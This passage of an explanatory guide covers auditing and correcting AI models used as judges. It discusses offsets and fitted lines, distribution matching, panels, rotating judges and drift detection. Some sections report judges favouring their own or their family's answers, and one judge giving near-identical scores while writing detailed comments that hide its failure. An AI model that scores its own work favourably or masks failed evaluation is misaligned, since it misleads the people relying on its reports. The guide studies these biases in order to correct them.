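| Severity or lenience | The gap from people is about the same on weak and strong answers | Add an offset |
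| Compression | Weak answers score too high and strong ones too low | Fit a line |
| Favouritism | The gap depends on the author, even after fitting a line | Leave out the judge's scores for its own or its family's answers |
| Errors with no pattern | The judge's scores barely rise with the human ratings | Use another judge |

If a judge scores the anchors 0.6 points too low on average, the auditor adds 0.6 to all its later scores. That wouldn't help the compressed judge from the score model, which gave a 2, a 3 and a 4 to answers worth 1, 3 and 5. Its scores need a line:

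corrected score = α + β × judge's score

The auditor chooses α and β to bring the corrected scores as close as possible to the human ratings of the anchors. For this judge α is −3 and β is 2, which turns 2, 3 and 4 back into 1, 3 and 5.

If β is positive, neither correction changes the order of the answers, so neither can help a judge that ranks them badly. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 ways of correcting judges on five datasets. The median rank correlation between judges and people was 0.494 both before and after correction.

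### What 100 human-rated essays can fix

Sunkavalli tested three corrections on the Portuguese practice essays from the August 2026 audit, using 100 essays as anchors and 400 others to measure the remaining error. The errors are root-mean-square errors on the 1,000-point scale, averaged over the judges:

| Correction | Error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Offset | 160 |
| Fitted line | 154 |
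| Matching the whole distribution | 178 |

The line beat the offset by so little that the difference could be chance. Most of the benefit came from the first few anchor essays, since an offset based on only 10 of them already cut the error to 167.

An error of about 150 points can still change the result for an essay near the pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges, wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. With an offset of about 148 points added to every score, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The offset has the same effect as lowering the judge's pass mark to about 452, so more essays pass, both good and bad. No offset would remove both kinds of mistake, but a school that considers one worse could choose a different offset to reduce it.

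The corrected judge was still wrong about 26% of the essays, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass-or-fail decisions unaided. Some of those errors may come from mistakes in the human scores. On one set of the English essays, Sunkavalli used the second trained rater's scores as the standard. The first rater wrongly failed 4% of the essays, while the uncorrected judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86%.

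### Why matching the whole distribution did worse

The third correction gives the judge's scores the same distribution as people's. If 20% of the judge's scores are 500 or lower, and 20% of people's are 640 or lower, a 500 becomes a 640. The corrected histogram matches people's almost perfectly, but the errors on individual essays are larger.

Suppose the correlation between judge and people is 0.5, and the judge scores an essay one standard deviation above its average. People will score such essays only half a standard deviation above theirs, on average. A fitted line predicts that half. Matching the distribution moves the essay up by the full standard deviation, because the corrected scores need as many high values as people gave. If SD is the standard deviation of the human scores and r is the correlation, the typical errors are

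fitted line: SD × √(1 − r²)

matched distribution: SD × √(2 × (1 − r))

In the essay audit, SD was about 180 points and r averaged 0.515, so the formulas give errors of 154 and 177 points, almost exactly what Sunkavalli measured. Sunkavalli attributes the larger error to overfitting, meaning that the correction fitted chance patterns in the 100 anchors, but the formulas suggest that more anchors would have helped very little.

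Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, points out that matching distributions doesn't take into account which judge score belongs with which human score. It would leave the randomly shuffled scores described earlier unchanged, because their histogram already matches that of the human scores. Fitting a line would give every answer the average score, because the shuffled scores have no relationship to the human ones, and this would at least make the problem obvious.

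Subasic and colleagues nevertheless ranked a version of distribution matching first of their 17 methods in November 2026, partly because one of their three measures was the Wasserstein distance from the human distribution, which this method minimises directly. The average size of its errors was 0.53 points on a five-point scale, about level with the best method's 0.52. Correcting scores with a line is therefore safer for decisions about individual answers, while matching is better for reporting what share of answers falls in each band.

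### How many anchors, and when to stop correcting

Fitting a line requires estimating both a slope and an intercept, so it needs more anchors (human-rated answers) than estimating a single offset. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), fitted lines gave no reliable improvement with fewer than about 40 anchors. Showing the judge the same anchors as examples in its prompt worked better.

A fitted line stops improving beyond about 100 anchors. Morandi built an artificial judge by distorting GPT-4's scores in a known way, partly along a curve, and then tried to recover the original scores. A line fitted to 100 anchors cut the average error from 0.74 points to 0.36, and the error was still 0.36 with 1,500 anchors. A small neural network that could follow the curve reached 0.34 with 100 anchors and 0.32 with 1,500. The network may help less with real judges, because Morandi chose a distortion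 that no line could fully undo.

The anchors also have to resemble the answers the judge will score later. Subasic and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each task or criterion, because a single correction would average away real differences between them. Every method did worst on BiGGen Bench, where each question has its own rubric.

Morandi argues that scores with a β below 0.3 have almost no relationship with people's scores, and suggests that the auditor stop correcting and investigate the judge's prompt once there is more than a 5% chance that β is that low. This rule can flag a good judge, because β is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of people's standard deviation to the judge's. A judge with a correlation of 0.9 has a β of 0.3 if its scores are three times as spread out as people's. The correlation is a better guide, provided the auditor allows for the reliability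 of the human ratings.

Correction can also make bad judges look trustworthy by making them agree. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) used 32 human-rated conversations between strangers to correct several judges, matching the average and standard deviation of each judge's scores to those of people's scores. It then applied the same corrections to phone calls in which a person booked or changed a flight, mostly with an AI agent. The average distance between the judges' score distributions for overall success fell from 1.44 to 0.29. But when the judges picked which of two calls handled the task better, their accuracy ranged from 38% to 65%. Always picking the shorter call was right 65% of the time, and people agreed with each other 84% of the time.

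### Leaving a judge out of its own answers

An auditor could estimate a judge's self-preference and subtract it, but a precise estimate takes hundreds of human ratings for each model it scores. Leaving out the judge's scores for its own answers is simpler. If the audit finds family preference, the judge should also skip answers from its developer's other models.

The catch is that different authors then face different judges. In the invented example of three judges that scored each other, judge A was one point too lenient, judge C was one point too harsh, and only A favoured itself. Leaving out the scores they gave themselves produces these averages:

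| | A's answers | B's answers | C's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Other judges, uncorrected | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Other judges, after removing severity | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Without a correction for severity, A and C tie, although A's answers are a full point better. C gains because its average leaves out scores from the harshest judge, C itself, while A loses because its average leaves out scores from the most lenient judge, A itself. The auditor should therefore correct for each judge's severity, using its scores for other authors, before leaving out its scores for itself. The problem is smaller with a large panel because each judge makes up less of the average.

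### Panels and shared errors

Averaging the scores of several judges cancels errors that differ between them. If one judge scores an answer a point too high and another scores it a point too low, their average is right. Errors that every judge shares stay in the average, however many judges there are.

The benefit therefore depends on how strongly the judges' errors are correlated. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), Yang, Hou and Yang took majority votes from repeated calls to the same judge on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky answer pairs. The errors across calls had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's models. By the formula for repeated calls given earlier, five votes with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes.

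Panels that mixed models from different developers also did worse than they would have if the judges' errors had been independent. A mixed panel still helps against self-preference, since each model can favor itself with only one vote. But the number of judges is a poor measure of how much evidence the panel provides.

### Rotating the judges

Running every judge on every answer is expensive. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, March 2026) proposed that judges take turns instead. The first judge scores the first answer, the second scores the second, and so on, starting again after the last judge. Each judge scores the same number of answers by each author, so its severity affects all authors equally. The questions must be in random order, or one judge might get all the mathematics questions and another all the poetry questions.

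Zhu and colleagues compared this with three other ways to spend five judge calls per question. Five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and also served as the judges, scoring from 1 to 10. The middle column gives the typical error in the average score of one author, Llama 3.3 70B, worked out from the paper's formulas. It leaves out the effect of which questions were chosen. The last column shows how often the top model differed from the one that the full panel put first:

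| Use of five calls per question | Typical error for Llama, in points | Different top model |
|---|---|---|
| One judge scores five answers | 0.71 | 51% |
| A random judge scores each of five answers | 0.07 | 33% |
| All five judges score one answer | 0.08 | 27% |
| The judges take turns on five answers | 0.06 | 20% |

More calls didn't help the single judge. With 50 calls per question, it still put a different model first about half the time, while rotation did so only 0.2% of the time. Most of the improvement comes from using several judges, and rotation adds a smaller gain at no extra cost. On MindEval, a test of mental health support, a single judge picked a different winner 20% of the time, while none of the three methods that used several judges ever did.

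The full panel's scores only approximate the truth, and rotation reproduces whatever biases the panel has. In the MindEval scores, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its own answers 4.84 on a scale of 1 to 5 and GPT-5.2's answers 3.39. Claude leads GPT by 0.50 points with all five judges, but by only 0.26 without the Claude judge. About half of Claude's lead therefore comes from its own scores, and rotation would preserve the full lead. Developers who rotate judges should still correct for severity and then exclude each judge's own answers from those it scores.

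### Pulling judges towards their consensus

A more ambitious method tries to correct each judge without any human ratings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, start with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every model has a rating, and after each comparison the winner takes points from the loser:

change in rating = K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much one comparison counts. UDA (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment) trains a small neural network to choose K for each comparison and to replace the 1 or 0 with a value in between. The network receives measures of how similar the two answers are to each other and to the answer the judge would write. It is trained to match the average rating across all the judges, so it learns adjustments that bring their ratings closer together.

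Zhang and colleagues trained UDA on 500 prompts, using ten models to both write and judge the answers, and tested it on 100 new prompts that also had human preferences. The standard deviation between judges' ratings of the same model fell by 63%. The judges' average correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812, but each correlation is imprecise because it compares only ten models.

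The plain average of the ten judges did even better, with a correlation of 0.89, so anyone who has run all ten can just average them. UDA could be more useful to a developer who trains the network once and later runs only one of the judges.

The method also depends on the consensus being right. If two of three judges overrate an author by a point and the third is accurate, moving all three to their average makes the accurate judge wrong by two thirds of a point. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA might reinforce a bias shared by most judges. When they removed the comparison with the judge's own answer in one test, the judges agreed with one another slightly more than under the full method, but their correlation with human judgments fell to 0.510, which is lower than with no correction.

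### When the judge changes version

Any correction applies only to the judge that the auditor measured. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays, and the average score shifted in every pair by more than chance could explain:

| Change | Shift in average score, in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
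| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' average score would fall by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation, even if their writing hadn't changed. Correcting each version separately with 100 anchors would remove the false decline on average, leaving an error of up to about 13 points in 95% of cases. The shifts had no consistent direction, even for the same developer, so the shift from one update can't be used to predict the next.

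Newer or larger judges aren't reliably more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases. Of 18 tests between neighbouring models, only two found differences that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. Accuracy on pairwise comparisons changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one MiniMax release to the next. The scores these releases give could still differ, because a judge that becomes equally harsher on both answers in a pair will still prefer the same one.

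Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, an October 2026 study, propose testing a new version on about 48 anchors before using it. The test asks three questions in order:

1. Can the new version still tell answers apart? If more than half its scores have the same value, or it barely separates good anchors from flawed ones, don't use it.
2. Does it rank the answers differently, by more than either version differs from itself when it scores them twice? If so, score the old answers again with the new version, or keep the old one.
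3. Do more than 10% of answers land on the other side of the pass mark? If so, and the first two checks are clear, correct the scores with the anchors.

Their study of research proposals includes an example of each. Qwen 3.6 was mostly just more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher, so no offset could convert one set of scores into the other. Gemma 4 also separated sound anchors from flawed ones much better, which suggests the new ranking was an improvement.

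Mistral Small 3.2 failed the first test because it gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so someone who read only the comments would have missed the problem. Changing from version 3.1 to 3.2 replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, but scoring them again with the same version would have replaced about 45% anyway, so the old judge was hardly dependable. Version 3.2 could still tell answers apart on code reviews, and rewording the prompt partly restored this ability on proposals. The test therefore has to use the prompt and the kind of answers that the judge will handle.

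Zhang and Yang chose their thresholds after seeing much of this data, then applied them unchanged to the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On the anchors, the new version was harsher by 0.45 standard deviations, and the test result called for a correction. The shift on the larger pool of proposals was 0.73 standard deviations, so the anchor estimate was in the right direction but too small. The correction reduced disagreements at the pass mark from 33% to 19% of proposals.

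### Regular checks and false alarms

A provider may change a judge without announcing it, so the auditor should have the judge score the same anchors again on a schedule. The auditor can then compare the new and old scores for each answer without human ratings. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

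The sample-size formula explains the difference. If the changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of 50 points, detecting a shift with 80% probability takes about 7.84 × 50² / shift² essays. That is 10 essays for a shift of 45 points and 54 for a shift of 19. The auditor should decide which shift would matter before choosing the number of anchors. The auditor should also save the old scores, because the old version of the judge may no longer be available.

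Teams commonly run an ordinary significance test every time a new score arrives, which makes false alarms more likely because each test is another chance to be wrong. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated this practice and found a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, each time the judge scores an anchor again, bets part of the stake that the gap between the judge's score and the human rating has changed. The auditor raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20. If the gap hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks. The threshold has to be higher when the auditor watches several criteria at once.

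Anchors also help explain a fall in a product's scores, which could mean a worse product or a harsher judge. The anchor answers never change, so only a change in the judge can systematically move their scores. Li runs one alarm on the product's scores and another on the anchors' scores, and concludes that the judge has changed if the anchor alarm goes off before the product alarm or soon after it. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, this method identified the cause in all 60 runs. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify because it also set off the product alarm, but the method still identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

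### What an audit report should state

Yang and colleagues recommend publishing enough detail for readers to separate a judge's behaviour from accidents of the procedure. Combined with the tests and corrections above, that means stating:

- **The judge:** the exact model version, prompt, scale, settings and dates, and how many replies the program could not read.
- **The answers:** how many there were, who wrote them, how many questions they came from and how the auditor chose them.
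- **The human reference:** how many people rated each answer and how reliable their average was.
- **The scores:** the histogram beside the human one, and the mean gap, slope and correlation, with confidence intervals.
- **Favouritism:** the estimate for the judge's own answers and its family's, the smallest bias the audit could have detected, and any scores left out.
- **Comparisons and panels:** how often verdicts changed when the order was reversed, and how closely the judges' errors were correlated.
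- **Corrections:** the method, the number of anchors, and the error that remained on answers not used to fit it.
- **Monitoring:** which anchors the judge scores again, how often, and how large a shift would raise the alarm.
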